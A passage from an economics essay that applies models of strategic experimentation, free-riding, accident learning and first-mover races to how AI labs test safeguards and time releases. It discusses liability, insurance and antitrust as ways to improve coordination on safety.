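The loss from free-riding depends on m, the discount rate divided by the rate at which successes arrive, and matters most when labs are impatient and research is slow. If successes arrive at ten times the discount rate, m is 0.1, and a lone lab stops when p falls to 0.083, while five cooperating labs stop at 0.019. Starting from p = 1/2, the labs would then miss a good safeguard 9% of the time acting separately and 2% of the time together.

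### Slowing down before the stop

The labs also learn too slowly before p falls to 1/3. When p is a little above 1/3, a lab would experiment if no other lab were doing so, but if the other four were experimenting at full effort, it would rather use the established safeguard and watch their results. It is therefore not stable for all the labs to experiment at full effort or for all of them to wait. In the only equilibrium where all the labs behave alike and respond only to the current p, each experiments just enough to leave the others indifferent between experimenting and waiting.

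For m = 1, s = 1 and g = 2, Keller and colleagues' formulas give the following totals, where a total of 1 equals one lab's full capacity.

| Probability that the new safeguard is good, p | Five cooperating labs | One lab alone | Five labs acting separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.45 | 5 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.35 | 5 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

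Separate labs work at full effort only while p is above about 0.484. At p = 0.40, the five labs together do about a sixth as much research as a single lab with no rivals would. As p approaches 1/3, effort falls so quickly that p never reaches that value. Each lab is still better off than it would be alone, because it does less of the research itself. But in the range where the labs use both safeguards, each lab's expected payoff is the same however many rivals it has, because free-riding cancels the benefit of having more labs to learn from.

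Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, show the temptation to wait in a version of their model where two players take turns and see each other's results. Their main subject is private results, which lead to more experimentation. Suppose that one more failure would bring p below the cutoff. If the first player experiments and fails, nobody experiments again. If the first player waits, the second will run the experiment and the first will learn just as much from it. Waiting is therefore better as long as the experiment loses money on current returns alone, because the first player avoids this loss.

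### Taking turns

Labs can avoid some of this delay by dividing the work unevenly. In a second group of equilibria, at any moment each lab puts all its effort into either the new safeguard or the old one, and the roles change as p falls.

In the most unequal of these equilibria, with two labs and the same numbers as before, both labs try the new safeguard while p is above 0.458. Only lab A tries it between 0.458 and 0.436, and only lab B tries it from 0.436 down to 1/3. At p = 0.40, total effort is 1, compared with 0.27 if the two labs behaved alike.

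The labs have to change roles at least once. If lab B did all the experimenting from 0.458 down to 1/3, lab A would gain so much from continued learning that, near the top of this range, it would be willing to experiment whatever B did. B would then do better to let A experiment there. Keller and colleagues show that total payoffs are higher when the labs share the work more equally, because they keep up a higher rate of research for longer. Even the most unequal arrangement gives a higher average payoff than the equilibrium in which all the labs behave alike.

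With a limited number of turns, research still stops when p falls to 1/3, because no lab will follow the one with the last turn, so that lab continues only as far as it would alone. Labs can avoid this by taking an unlimited number of ever shorter turns, so that there is no last turn. If a lab skips its turn, p stays too high for the next lab's turn to begin, and the lab that skipped loses the information the next lab would have produced. Research can then continue almost to the cooperative cutoff of 1/7, but with only one of the five labs working at a time.

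This last arrangement is mostly of theoretical interest. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021) point out in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* that it has no equivalent when players can change course only at fixed intervals, as real labs do. It is easier to imagine labs taking a few longer turns, for example with one lab testing a safeguard on its current model and a rival testing it on the next.

### Can threats restore cooperation?

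In the same paper, Hörner and colleagues give the main reply to these results. Bolton and Harris, and Keller and colleagues, assume that players respond only to the current probability, p, and not to who did the work. Hörner and colleagues let players respond to past behaviour as well, and find that much of the inefficiency comes from ruling this out.

Their players all experiment until p falls to a common cutoff. If one player stops early, the others punish it by stopping too, unless p is very high, and the punishment may end at a randomly chosen time. When p is below the cutoff at which a lone player would stop, anyone who stops early ends all the experiments, including those it hoped to learn from. Each player therefore has to weigh the information from all N experiments against the cost of its own, which is the same comparison a cooperating group would make.

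The threat is fully effective only if the punished player would not carry on alone. This is the case when payoffs have a diffusion component, a continuous random fluctuation around an average that depends on whether the option is good. Such payoffs change p only slightly in a short interval, so p is still in the range where a lone player would stop. Hörner and colleagues prove that the players can then come as close as they like to full efficiency, with everyone working at full effort down to the cooperative cutoff, if they can revise their decisions often enough.

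When a single success proves that the safeguard works, as in Keller and colleagues' model, threats achieve much less. After a success, all the labs use the new safeguard whatever anyone did before, so they cannot punish a lab that did too little research. Without a success, a lab at the cutoff expects the others to stop anyway. Research in the five-lab example therefore still ends when p falls to 1/3. However, threats can prevent nearly all of the slowdown before p reaches that cutoff. At p = 0.40, the five labs could work at their full combined capacity of 5 instead of 0.17.

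Hörner and colleagues also give an example between these extremes. Five players try an option that produces successes whether it is good or bad, but only a fifth as often if it is bad. The table shows where they stop.

| How the five players behave | Stop when p falls to |
|---|---|
| Each ignores the others | 0.455 |
| All alike, responding only to p | 0.450 |
| Best equilibrium with threats | 0.399 |
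| Full cooperation | 0.270 |

The encouragement effect lowers the cutoff by only 0.005. Players can lower it much further by threatening to withhold their experiments from free-riders, but not to the cooperative level. At p = 0.27, a success would raise p to about 0.65, well above 0.455, where even a lone player continues. A free-rider would then gain by continuing alone even if the others withheld their experiments, so the punishment is too weak to hold everyone to the cooperative cutoff.

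If these payoffs also had even a weak diffusion component, threats could lower the cutoff to the cooperative level. A weak component is enough because the theorem applies in the limit where players revise their decisions more and more often. If decisions are months apart, even gradual evidence can change p a lot between them, and the theorem no longer guarantees efficiency.

### What this requires of labs

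Threats of this kind work only if labs can see what their rivals test and what they find. Outsiders can see when a lab releases a product, but usually not how much effort it put into testing. A lab that publishes no findings may have tested and found nothing, or it may not have tested at all. Rivals can't tell which, so if they try to punish a lab for not testing, they risk punishing one that did.

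Labs would also need to respond quickly and receive evidence that accumulates gradually. Solaiman allowed weeks or years for research on a system's social effects, which is a long time for rivals to wait before they can react. Some evidence does accumulate gradually, such as many users' ratings of a model's answers. But a single successful attack can prove that a safeguard fails, and after that no lab needs its rivals to keep testing it.

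Labs' threat to punish a rival by stopping their own safety tests is hard to believe, because they would otherwise have wanted to run those tests. Their staff, customers and regulators might not accept this, and if the models were already in use, stopping the tests would also harm the public. A lab could more plausibly threaten to withhold a shared benefit from one rival, such as early access to its test results. Hörner and colleagues expect that additional tools of this kind would make cooperation easier.

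The theory also assumes that players affect each other only through information. Hörner and colleagues think their results carry over to firms that compete for customers if a rival's research does a firm more good than harm. In the one-round example, this holds when the rival's finding saves a lab more than it costs the lab in lost sales. If the lost sales are larger, labs have little reason to encourage each other's research, and a lab that stopped its own research to punish a rival would help the rival.

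In laboratory experiments with the model of Keller and colleagues, moreover, participants tended to take turns and did not follow the efficient rule.

Labs could instead explicitly agree to pay for each other's findings. In the one-round example, if each of the three rivals promised the tester 0.16 for a finding, the tester would raise its effort from 0.2 to 0.68. The tester would have to prove the finding, and the rivals would have to pay even though they could use it without paying. Funding a joint testing programme in advance avoids the risk that rivals won't pay.

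Labs have taken some steps toward sharing what they learn about risks. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's models. It covered only models that were already public, so the findings came too late to affect the decisions to release them. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both labs, Google, Meta and Microsoft, also have a voluntary arrangement for sharing safety information, but few details of how it works are public.

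Under American antitrust law, courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal without weighing its benefits. Felstead thinks a contract to pause development after a failed safety test could be treated this way. For most other agreements, courts compare the good and bad effects on competition, so a plan to divide up tests and share the results is more likely to be legal. A lab that matches its rivals' testing on its own probably breaks no law, since this kind of violation requires an agreement. But labs would find it hard to settle on a common cutoff or decide whose turn it is without talking to each other.

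Public statements can also lead to lawsuits. In September 2026, subscribers to four chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The complaint relies largely on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive and supportive public replies from leaders of the other three companies on the same day (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown, but the administration dismissed the request (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). These disputes are about slowing development, and an agreement to test more would be easier to defend if it left each lab free to decide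 when to release.

Labs could also pay for tests jointly through compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers a mutual insurer, owned by the labs it insures. If every lab had to join, each would contribute to safety research through the insurer and none could leave the cost to its rivals. In the one-round example, the insurer would count the savings at all four labs and choose an effort of 0.68, if the labs gave it enough access to their models to run the test.

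## Learning from accidents instead of successes

In 2013 Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 jet, after a series of incidents in which lithium-ion batteries may have caused fires on Boeing's 787 Dreamliner. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) uses this example to introduce a model in which firms learn about a technology from its breakdowns. A breakdown is a costly, visible failure that provides evidence the technology is unsafe. Airbus learned from Boeing's breakdowns without having any of its own.

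In the success-based model, labs look for a safeguard that works, and one success is enough to show that they have found it. Firms usually learn about danger from accidents instead. One bad accident may prove that a technology is unsafe, although no single use can prove it safe.

### Why silence is good news

If only a dangerous technology has accidents, q falls while none occur, as in the earlier calculation for incident-free use. *Balanced Social Learning* (2026) gives the rule for separate trials. If a bad option produces bad news with probability b in each trial, every trial without bad news multiplies the odds that the option is good (the probability that it is good divided by the probability that it is bad) by 1/(1 − b). Whatever the starting odds, doubling them takes 69 such trials if b is 1% and about 6,900 if b is 0.01%.

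While no news arrives, labs waiting for a success grow discouraged and wind down their research, whereas firms watching for accidents grow more confident and use the technology more, until an accident happens or everybody has adopted it. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a model by Frick and Ishii in which many small buyers get occasional chances to adopt a technology permanently. If only good news can arrive, every buyer who gets a chance adopts up to a certain date, and then adoption stops unless there has been a success. If only bad news can arrive, only some of the buyers who get a chance adopt during a certain period, because waiting might save them from a mistake. In that case, adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first and faster later.

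A period without accidents is informative only about accidents that have had a chance to happen. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that safety engineers distinguish accidents from hazards, which are conditions in a system that can lead to an accident but have not yet done so. If a hazard causes harm only in rare circumstances, the accident rate a is small, and even a long record without accidents hardly lowers q. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that some side effects may become visible only when a technology has been in wide use for long enough. A small trial lasting years and a large one lasting a week could then both fail to reveal such effects.

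### How much danger is worth exploring

In Keller and Rady's model, each of N firms divides its activity between an established technology and a new one. The established technology costs s per period (in the success-based model, s was a return). The new one costs nothing if it is safe. If it is dangerous, it fails at rate a, and each failure costs the firm using it h, where ah is greater than s. The new technology is either safe or dangerous for all the firms, and they see each other's use and failures. After the first failure, they all know it is dangerous and return to the established technology for good.

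A firm that considered only current costs would use the new technology as long as the expected damage, qah, was below s. With r = a = 1, s = 1 and h = 3, that means up to q = 1/3. (The discount rate r is unrealistically high, to keep the numbers simple.)

Now suppose that the N firms cooperate and all use the new technology until it fails. If it is safe, they never pay anything. If it is dangerous, the first failure arrives at rate Na, so a cost of 1 at that moment has a present value of Na/(r + Na). The failure costs h/N per firm on average, and from then on every firm pays s per period, which is worth s/r. The expected cost per firm is therefore

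q · [Na/(r + Na)] · (h/N + s/r).

Staying with the established technology costs s/r. The two are equal when

q = s(r + Na)/(rah + Nas),

which is the group's cutoff belief (here a maximum, since q measures danger). With the numbers above, it is 0.5 for one firm and 0.75 for five.

At q = 0.6, for example, a lone firm that tried the new technology would expect to lose 1.2, compared with 1 if it used the established one. Five cooperating firms would expect to lose only 0.8 each, because the first accident harms one of them and all five learn from it.

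### What separate firms do

Firms that each look after their own costs do not go as far. Consider a firm whose four rivals are already using the new technology fully. If it joins them, it pays an extra qah − s per period. In return, its own use uncovers the danger at rate qa. An immediate discovery saves it ah − s per period until the group would have found out anyway, and this saving has a present value of (ah − s)/(r + Na). The firm is indifferent when

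qah − s = qa(ah − s)/(r + Na),

and solving for q gives

q = s/[ah − a(ah − s)/(r + Na)].

For five firms this is 0.375. At that point, a firm that joins in loses 0.125 per period and gains information worth the same amount. At higher values of q, full use by everyone is not stable. If the firms all behave alike, each cuts back to partial use, as the labs did in the success-based model. Keller and Rady's formulas give the totals below, where 1 is one firm's full capacity.

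| Probability of danger, q | Five cooperating firms | One firm alone | Five firms acting separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 0.45 | 5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.55 | 5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Free-riding is severe in the middle of this range. Just below q = 0.5, the five firms together use the technology only about 64% as much as a single firm without rivals would. Free-riding gets worse when accidents are more frequent. If accidents came ten times as often and each did a tenth of the damage, a lone firm would experiment up to q = 0.85 and five cooperating firms up to 0.96. But five firms acting separately would still use the technology fully only up to 0.38, since each could expect to learn the answer from the others soon.

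### Why rivals still extend the experiment

Although the five firms free-ride, they continue to experiment a little up to q = 0.59, whereas a lone firm would stop at q = 0.5. This is the encouragement effect, which was missing when one success settled the question.

Suppose q is 0.55. A short trial will most likely pass without an accident, which lowers q slightly. At a lower q the other firms use the technology more, and their use may reveal the danger before the first firm has an accident of its own. The firm therefore learns from its own trial and may also learn from its rivals' later use. In the success-based model, by contrast, a trial without news discouraged rivals from using the technology.

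Keller and Rady suggest that the aircraft makers could start using a new battery sooner because they can learn from each other, even if they did not compete for customers. This makes up only part of the shortfall, because cooperating firms would experiment up to 0.75.

The firm that goes first can even do better than the one that waits. With two firms and the same numbers, in one equilibrium firm A uses the technology alone while q falls from 0.58 to 0.54, firm B then uses it alone until q reaches 0.43, and after that both use it. At q = 0.55, A's expected cost is 0.89 and B's is 1, the same as if B never used the technology. B gains nothing from A's trial because, if no accident happens, B has to run the next, longer trial alone.

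Free information does not always help firms either. When five firms all behave alike at q = 0.45, each has an expected cost of 0.629. A public report equally likely to move q to 0.40 or to 0.50 would raise this to 0.641 on average. Each firm could make a better decision with the report, but the change in its rivals' use would hurt it more than the better decision would help. This applies only to small pieces of news. Watching a rival use the technology still lowers a firm's expected cost, because it may reveal the danger for certain.

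Threats to stop experimenting might also work better here than in the success-based model. At the cooperative cutoff of 0.75, a short quiet trial leaves q just below 0.75, and an accident raises it to 1. Either way, a firm would not continue alone if the others stopped, so if its slacking made them stop, it would learn nothing more. Hörner and colleagues therefore conjecture, but do not prove, that firms able to react quickly could sustain full cooperation.

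### Public accidents, hidden usage

All this assumes that firms can see how much their rivals use the technology. *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016) studies the case where accidents are public but usage is hidden. Tax evasion is one of its examples, since people evade taxes in private but are typically caught in public. An AI company could be in a similar position if a rival's accident makes the news but the rival doesn't publish how many customers let its model act unsupervised.

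When no accident has happened, a firm cannot tell whether the technology is safe or its rivals have not started. If a rival is about to start, the firm would rather wait and learn from the rival's experience. If the rival won't start for a long time, the firm would rather start immediately, because it would learn nothing while it waited. With two firms whose q is between 0.43 and 0.5, no pair of fixed starting dates suits both. If one started immediately and the other followed at its best date, the first would do better to wait until after the second had started. In equilibrium, each firm therefore picks its starting date at random.

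When usage is hidden, each firm uses only the established technology until its starting date and only the new one afterwards, rather than settling on partial use as it did when usage was visible. This happens because a firm that secretly uses the new technology a little more than planned and has no accident becomes more confident than its rivals, so it wants to use it even more.

Under Bonatti and Hörner's formulas, each of five firms at q = 0.45 has a 6% chance of starting immediately, a 17% chance of starting at some point in the next 0.79 periods, and a 77% chance of waiting until the end of that time. There is a 75% chance that no firm starts immediately, in which case all five at first wait for information that nobody is producing. If usage were visible and no accident occurred, all five would be using the technology fully after about 0.14 periods.

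The firms also come to disagree. After 0.79 periods without an accident, a firm that started immediately believes q is 0.21, while one that has waited believes it is 0.375. Both have seen the same public record, but only the first knows that at least one firm has been testing the technology all along.

The table gives each firm's expected cost at q = 0.45, where the established technology costs 1.

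| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Separate firms, visible usage | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Separate firms, hidden usage | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Each firm entirely alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When usage is hidden, adding firms brings no benefit, because each firm waits longer when it has more rivals to learn from. The encouragement effect also disappears, since a trial nobody knows about cannot encourage anyone. As a result, no firm starts if q is 0.5 or more.

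Visible usage helps because it discourages firms from using the technology less than expected. If one does, the others see that they have less reassuring evidence and cut back too, so that firm learns less from them.

The comparison reverses when labs learn from good news. When a lab visibly neglects its research on a new safeguard, its rivals have seen fewer failed attempts than they expected, so they stay more hopeful and work harder later, which rewards the lab for slacking. If they cannot see the neglect, they assume that the lab tried and failed, and they lose hope as quickly as if it had. Bonatti and Hörner conclude that in the success-based model with hidden effort, every lab would work at full effort until the probability of success fell to the lone lab's cutoff. The labs would still give up too soon, but they would not slow down beforehand.

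Rules on reporting usage therefore have a stronger case when firms are watching for accidents than when they are searching for a safeguard.

Bonatti and Hörner find that when firms cannot see each other's usage and start at random dates, an intermediary, such as a trade association, could lower everyone's costs by privately advising each firm when to begin. A subsidy would increase experimentation but leave the starting dates uncoordinated. Bonatti and Hörner prefer a form of group insurance, in which the other firms partly compensate a firm that has an accident. With the right amount of compensation, this insurance produces the cooperative outcome whether or not usage is visible.

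### Who pays for an accident with an AI model

In these models, the firm that uses the technology bears all the damage. With AI, much of the harm may fall on the developer's customers and on people who have never used its product.

Suppose each accident still does damage of 3 but the firm pays only 1.5. A lone firm then experiments up to q = 0.8 instead of 0.5. Five separate firms all use the technology fully up to 0.71 and to some extent up to 0.85. If everyone's costs count, all five should use it fully up to 0.75 and not at all above that. At q = 0.45, paying for only half the damage happens to offset the free-riding, so all five firms use the technology fully, as they should. At q = 0.8, they keep experimenting when they should stop.

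Hörner and Skrzypacz wrote in 2016 that they knew of no model in which strategic interaction leads to too much experimentation. In this example, the excess comes from harm that the firm doesn't pay for, and a firm without rivals would also experiment too much.

### Ambiguous and concealed failures

An accident involving an AI model may not prove that the model is dangerous. A customer may have set it up badly, or a criminal may have found a trick that would work on any model. Keller and Rady also study the case where a safe technology occasionally fails. If it fails a tenth as often as a dangerous one, an accident raises q from 0.05 to 0.34, or from 0.2 to 0.71. With failure rates of 0.1 for the safe technology and 1 for the dangerous one, and the other numbers as before, even a lone firm would continue at q = 0.34. The cutoffs no longer have a simple formula, but free-riding and the encouragement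 effect both remain.

Bonatti and Hörner could not fully solve the ambiguous case with hidden usage, but they expect firms to disagree more in that case. After an accident, firms that started early have more accident-free experience to weigh against it, so they may resume while the others stay away. Or all of them may stop, which would end learning and make their different beliefs permanent.

Developers may also conceal failures. Rivals then have to draw conclusions from behaviour, as in the model of Renault and colleagues, where players see each other's choices but not the results. Their players are looking for successes, but similar reasoning applies to accidents. If a developer would withdraw a product after an accident, continued sales are evidence of safety. But if customers pay for most of the damage, the developer might keep selling the product even after an accident, so continued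 sales are only weak evidence.

### When one failure is too many

The benefit of having many firms experiment depends on each accident hurting only the firm where it happens. If one accident caused each of the five firms a loss of 3, then as a group they would want to use the technology only up to q = 0.30, instead of 0.75. That is below the lone firm's cutoff of 0.5, so a larger group should be more cautious in this case.

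A catastrophe could also be impossible to recover from. Its lessons would then come too late to help, as they do for the single developer that cannot withdraw its release. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats an irreversible loss of human control over AI as a hazard rate, the chance that it happens in a given month if it has not happened already. At a rate of 1% a month, the chance of losing control within a year is about 11%.

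Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of carrying this hazard and is otherwise safe. A year without the catastrophe would be some evidence of safety, but it would lower q only from 0.20 to 0.18. That is little to learn from a year of deployment with a 2.3% chance of the catastrophe.

According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), nearly all of learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from any error. The paper instead proposes an AI agent that can ask a human mentor for help, performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help. A developer could similarly learn from warnings and near misses while somebody can still step in.

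Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator overseeing a firm whose technology cannot be scaled back. The firm may know more than the regulator, and may care less about harm to others or gain more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm can scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. They prove that this limit gives the best worst-case result, whatever the firm privately learns. The firm can still scale up more slowly if its own information is worrying.

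Extreme caution also has a drawback if the fear behind it is mistaken. In Keller and Rady's model, firms know the average cost of a failure, h, from the start, whereas *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a regulator or insurer who greatly overestimates how likely or severe a catastrophe is. Nobody uses the technology when q is above the cutoff, so q never falls and use cannot correct the mistake. Evidence would have to come from tests that do not risk the catastrophe.

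## First-mover advantage against waiting

In most of the models so far, firms learn from each other without competing for customers. But a developer that waits for a rival's results may lose most of the market to that rival while it waits. Choi and colleagues add a second firm to their single-firm model to weigh this loss against the value of the information.

### A game with two firms

Each firm decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to release its technology in the first period or spend that period beta testing. A firm with the market to itself earns or loses what it would in the single-firm model. Both firms have the same probability of danger (q), liability (L), test quality (β) and weight on the second period (δ).

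Many AI systems build on a few similar models, so they may share the same faults. The risk correlation, ρ, measures how much more likely one firm's technology is to be unsafe if the other's is unsafe. It runs from 0, where the two risks are independent, to 1, where the technologies are either both safe or both unsafe. If each technology has probability q of being unsafe, the probability that both are safe is (1 − q)² + ρq(1 − q). With q = 0.4, this is 36% when ρ = 0 and 60% when ρ = 1.

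Test results are private, but everyone can see how a release turns out. In the second period, a firm that waited therefore knows its own test result and, if its rival released early, how that release turned out.

If both firms release at the same time, each has half the market and so half the profit or liability. If only one releases early and its technology is safe, it keeps a share k of the second-period market, and the follower gets 1 − k. The first-mover advantage is the amount by which k exceeds one half. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for it. Early users supply data that improve the model, a lab can use its own best model to build the next one, and customers who have adapted their work to one product find it hard to switch. They also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that user data matter less when rivals can get similar data or when additional data soon stop improving the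 product.

With perfectly correlated risks, a firm's expected profit is

½[(1 − q)(1 + δ) − qL] if both firms release early,

(1 − q)(1 + δk) − qL if it alone does,

δ(1 − q)(1 − k) if only its rival does, and

½δ[(1 − q) − q(1 − β²)L] if neither does.

The follower pays no liability because it enters only after seeing that the rival's technology is safe. If neither firm releases early, each relies on its own test, and the probability that at least one of the two tests misses a danger is 1 − β².

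A firm has two reasons to release early. If it expects its rival to wait, it can pre-empt the rival and gain the larger share of the later market. If it expects its rival to release, it may release too, for fear of missing out and being left with the smaller share. Choi and colleagues measure each incentive by how much more the firm earns from releasing than from waiting, given the rival's choice.

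### Two cases with opposite results

Suppose L = 2, δ = 1 and the risks are perfectly correlated. In the first case, q = 0.44, the first mover keeps 60% of the later market (k = 0.6) and a test detects 75% of dangers (β = 0.75). The table shows firm A's expected profit, then firm B's.

| | B releases early | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A releases early | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.016, 0.224 |
| A waits | 0.224, 0.016 | 0.0875, 0.0875 |

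Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither releases early. Each earns 0.0875 instead of the 0.12 it would have earned if both had released early.

The two firms together would earn just as much, 0.24, if only one released early, because when risks are perfectly correlated, both firms learn everything from one release. But the firm that went first would get only 0.016 of it. If the follower paid the leader 0.1 to go first, both would be better off than if they both waited.

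Part of the problem is that each firm sees only its own test results. If both technologies are unsafe, there is a 44% chance that at least one firm's test misses the danger and that firm releases. If the firms pooled their results, they would release only if both tests missed the danger, and the chance of that is 6%. Waiting would then be worth about 0.25 to each firm, more than twice as much as if both released early.

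In the second case, q = 0.40, the first mover keeps 90% of the later market and a test detects 95% of dangers.

| | B releases early | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A releases early | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.06 |
| A waits | 0.06, 0.34 | 0.261, 0.261 |

Now each firm does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. The result is a race to the bottom in which both release early and earn 0.20 each, although each would have earned 0.261 if both had waited.

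Better tests alone would not stop this race. Even with a perfect test, a firm would earn 0.34 by releasing while its rival waited, but only 0.30 if both waited.

If q rises to 0.45 and everything else in the second case stays the same, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. If its rival waits, a firm earns 0.231 by waiting and 0.145 by releasing. If its rival releases, it earns 0.10 by releasing and 0.055 by waiting. Each firm does best by matching its rival, so both may wait or both may release. Choi and colleagues call the outcome in which both release a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. This race should be easier to prevent than the one at q = 0.40, because a believable promise by one firm to wait would be enough to make the other wait.

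### What moves the outcome

With L = 2, δ = 1 and perfectly correlated risks, a firm releases alongside a rival that it expects to release if

q < k/(k + 1).

It pre-empts a rival that it expects to wait if

q < (k + 0.5)/(k + 1.5 + β²).

The firms' joint profit is highest with an early release if

q < 1/(1 + 2β²).

The table gives these three cutoffs for four combinations of k and β.

| First mover's share, k | Test quality, β | Releases alongside its rival if q is below | Pre-empts a waiting rival if q is below | Joint profit favours early release if q is below |
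|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.413 | 0.471 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.375 | 0.366 | 0.357 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.474 | 0.473 | 0.471 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.474 | 0.424 | 0.357 |

The first-mover advantage raises the first two cutoffs but not the third, because it only moves customers from one firm to the other. A larger k therefore always pushes the firms towards releasing too early.

A better test makes waiting more attractive, but more so for the firms jointly than for each firm individually. With k = 0.9, raising β from 0.75 to 0.95 lowers the joint cutoff by 0.114 and the pre-emption cutoff by only 0.049. The fear-of-missing-out cutoff doesn't change, because a firm that waits while its rival releases can learn from that release and doesn't need its own test. Better tests can therefore make early releases rarer while widening the range of q in which the firms race. The three cutoffs coincide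 when β² = 1/(2k), which is a detection rate of 91% for k = 0.6 and 75% for k = 0.9. Firms may release early too rarely if tests are worse than this, and too often if they are better.

Risk correlation is easiest to understand with a perfect test, because firms then have nothing to learn from a release. Take q = 0.4, L = 2 and k = 0.9 again. Releasing early costs a lone firm 0.2 in the first period, or 0.1 if its rival also releases and shares the loss. In return the firm gains

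δ × (the probability that both technologies are safe) × (k − ½),

because a lead in the market is valuable only if the rival also has a safe product to sell. The gain is 0.144 if the risks are independent, so the firms race only if each expects the other to. Once ρ is above 0.58, the gain exceeds 0.2 and both firms release early whatever they expect. If k were 0.6, the gain would never be more than 0.06 and both would wait.

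With weaker tests, a higher correlation also makes a rival's release more informative, which gives a firm a reason to wait for it. Suppose q is 0.4 and ρ is 0.5, and a firm's own test finds nothing but its rival's technology turns out to be unsafe. If the test detects 75% of dangers, the firm puts its own probability of danger at 37% and gives up, because with L = 2 release is worthwhile only when that probability is below a third. If the test detects 95%, the firm puts the probability at 10% and releases anyway. The rival's failure then doesn't change the firm's decision, so the firm had no reason to wait for the rival's results.

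Firms can free-ride even when the risks are independent. A first mover whose technology is unsafe leaves the market, and a firm that waited may then have all the customers. Choi and colleagues find that this prospect can deter early releases when the first-mover advantage is small.

For imperfect correlation, they analyse the case L = δ = 1. The possible distortion is a race to the bottom when q is below a threshold, which is 0.55 if k is 0.6 and 0.64 if k is 0.9. Between that threshold and q = 0.73, the possible distortion is too few early releases. Above 0.73, whatever the value of k, there is no distortion because nobody would release early even if the firms cooperated. Within each of the first two ranges, the distortion arises only for some values of ρ and β. A higher correlation makes a race more likely in the first range and generally makes too few early releases more likely in the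 second. These results leave out races driven by fear of missing out, which can occur in both ranges.

Few developers would release a technology they thought more likely than not to cause a catastrophe. The probabilities in this example are so high because the liability is only one period's profit. A larger liability produces the same conflict at lower risk. If L were 20 in the second case, the firms would be certain to race when q was between 5.2% and 6.9%. Below 4.8%, an early release would be profitable within one period, and the firms' joint profit would also be highest if they released immediately.

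### Too few releases for whom?

Choi and colleagues call the first case "insufficient entry", but it is insufficient only for the firms' joint profit. That profit leaves out the benefit to consumers, C, and any harm to society, D, beyond what the firms pay. With perfectly correlated risks and δ = 1, society prefers early release only if

(1 − q)(1 + C) > qβ²D.

In the first case, this requires D to be less than 2.26(1 + C). By the single-firm formula, a liability of 2 is correct when D is exactly 2(1 + C). So society benefits from the firms' reluctance if the harm is more than 13% above the level for which the liability is correct. For example, with C = 1 and D = 10, society's expected loss is 2.16 if both firms release early and 0.81 if both wait. Society would do better still if neither firm ever released.

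Whenever D is large and the two periods count about equally, society prefers that no firm release early. Choi and colleagues find that this reverses if the second period counts for much more than the first (over 2.3 times as much in the first case). Early release puts the harm in the first period and waiting puts it in the second, so a high δ gives more weight to the harm from waiting. This seems a poor reason to release early, because a high δ represents a long future in which to earn profits, whereas the catastrophe is a single event whose harm doesn't grow with the length of that future.

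A correct liability makes the firms' joint interest match society's, but it does not stop them from racing. If C = 1 and D = 4, the correct L is 2, as in the second case. Society then gains 0.80 from the race but would gain 1.04 if both firms waited.

Choi and colleagues therefore propose setting the right liability first, then reducing the first-mover advantage and the similarity between models. They suggest public support for open-weight models, which give customers an alternative to the leader's product, and wider access to computing power and data for academic researchers. However, if many firms build on the same open-weight model, the first-mover advantage could shrink while their models become more similar. The economic model also assumes that developers can withdraw an unsafe technology, which they can't do once they have published the weights.

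A higher liability would also stop the race in the second case. If L were above 2.2, each firm would wait if it expected the other to, and above 2.7 each would wait regardless. The firms would then be somewhat too cautious about releasing in the second period. A more serious problem, as with a single developer, is that the firms may be unable to pay.

Where such measures are not enough, Choi and colleagues think direct regulation based on risk, like the EU's AI Act, may be justified. In their model, a ban on first-period releases would raise each firm's profit in the second case from 0.20 to 0.261, because both would test in the meantime. But a compulsory delay can backfire if firms respond by announcing their systems sooner. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), an AI system's quality improves with development time, but firms release too early to gain an advantage. If the law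 imposes a waiting period between announcement and release, firms race to announce. Because quality is fixed at the announcement, the released systems are worse than they would have been without the rule. A minimum quality standard avoids this and can produce the best outcome for society.

The main limitation of the two-firm model is that β is fixed, so competition changes when firms release but not how hard they test. A real lab in a hurry might also cut its tests short, and one that expected to learn from a rival's release might not test carefully. In the second case, both firms release without using their tests, so neither would have paid to develop a good one. Choi and colleagues leave investment in safety to later research, so their results can't show whether competition makes the technology itself more dangerous.

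### When one disaster hits every firm

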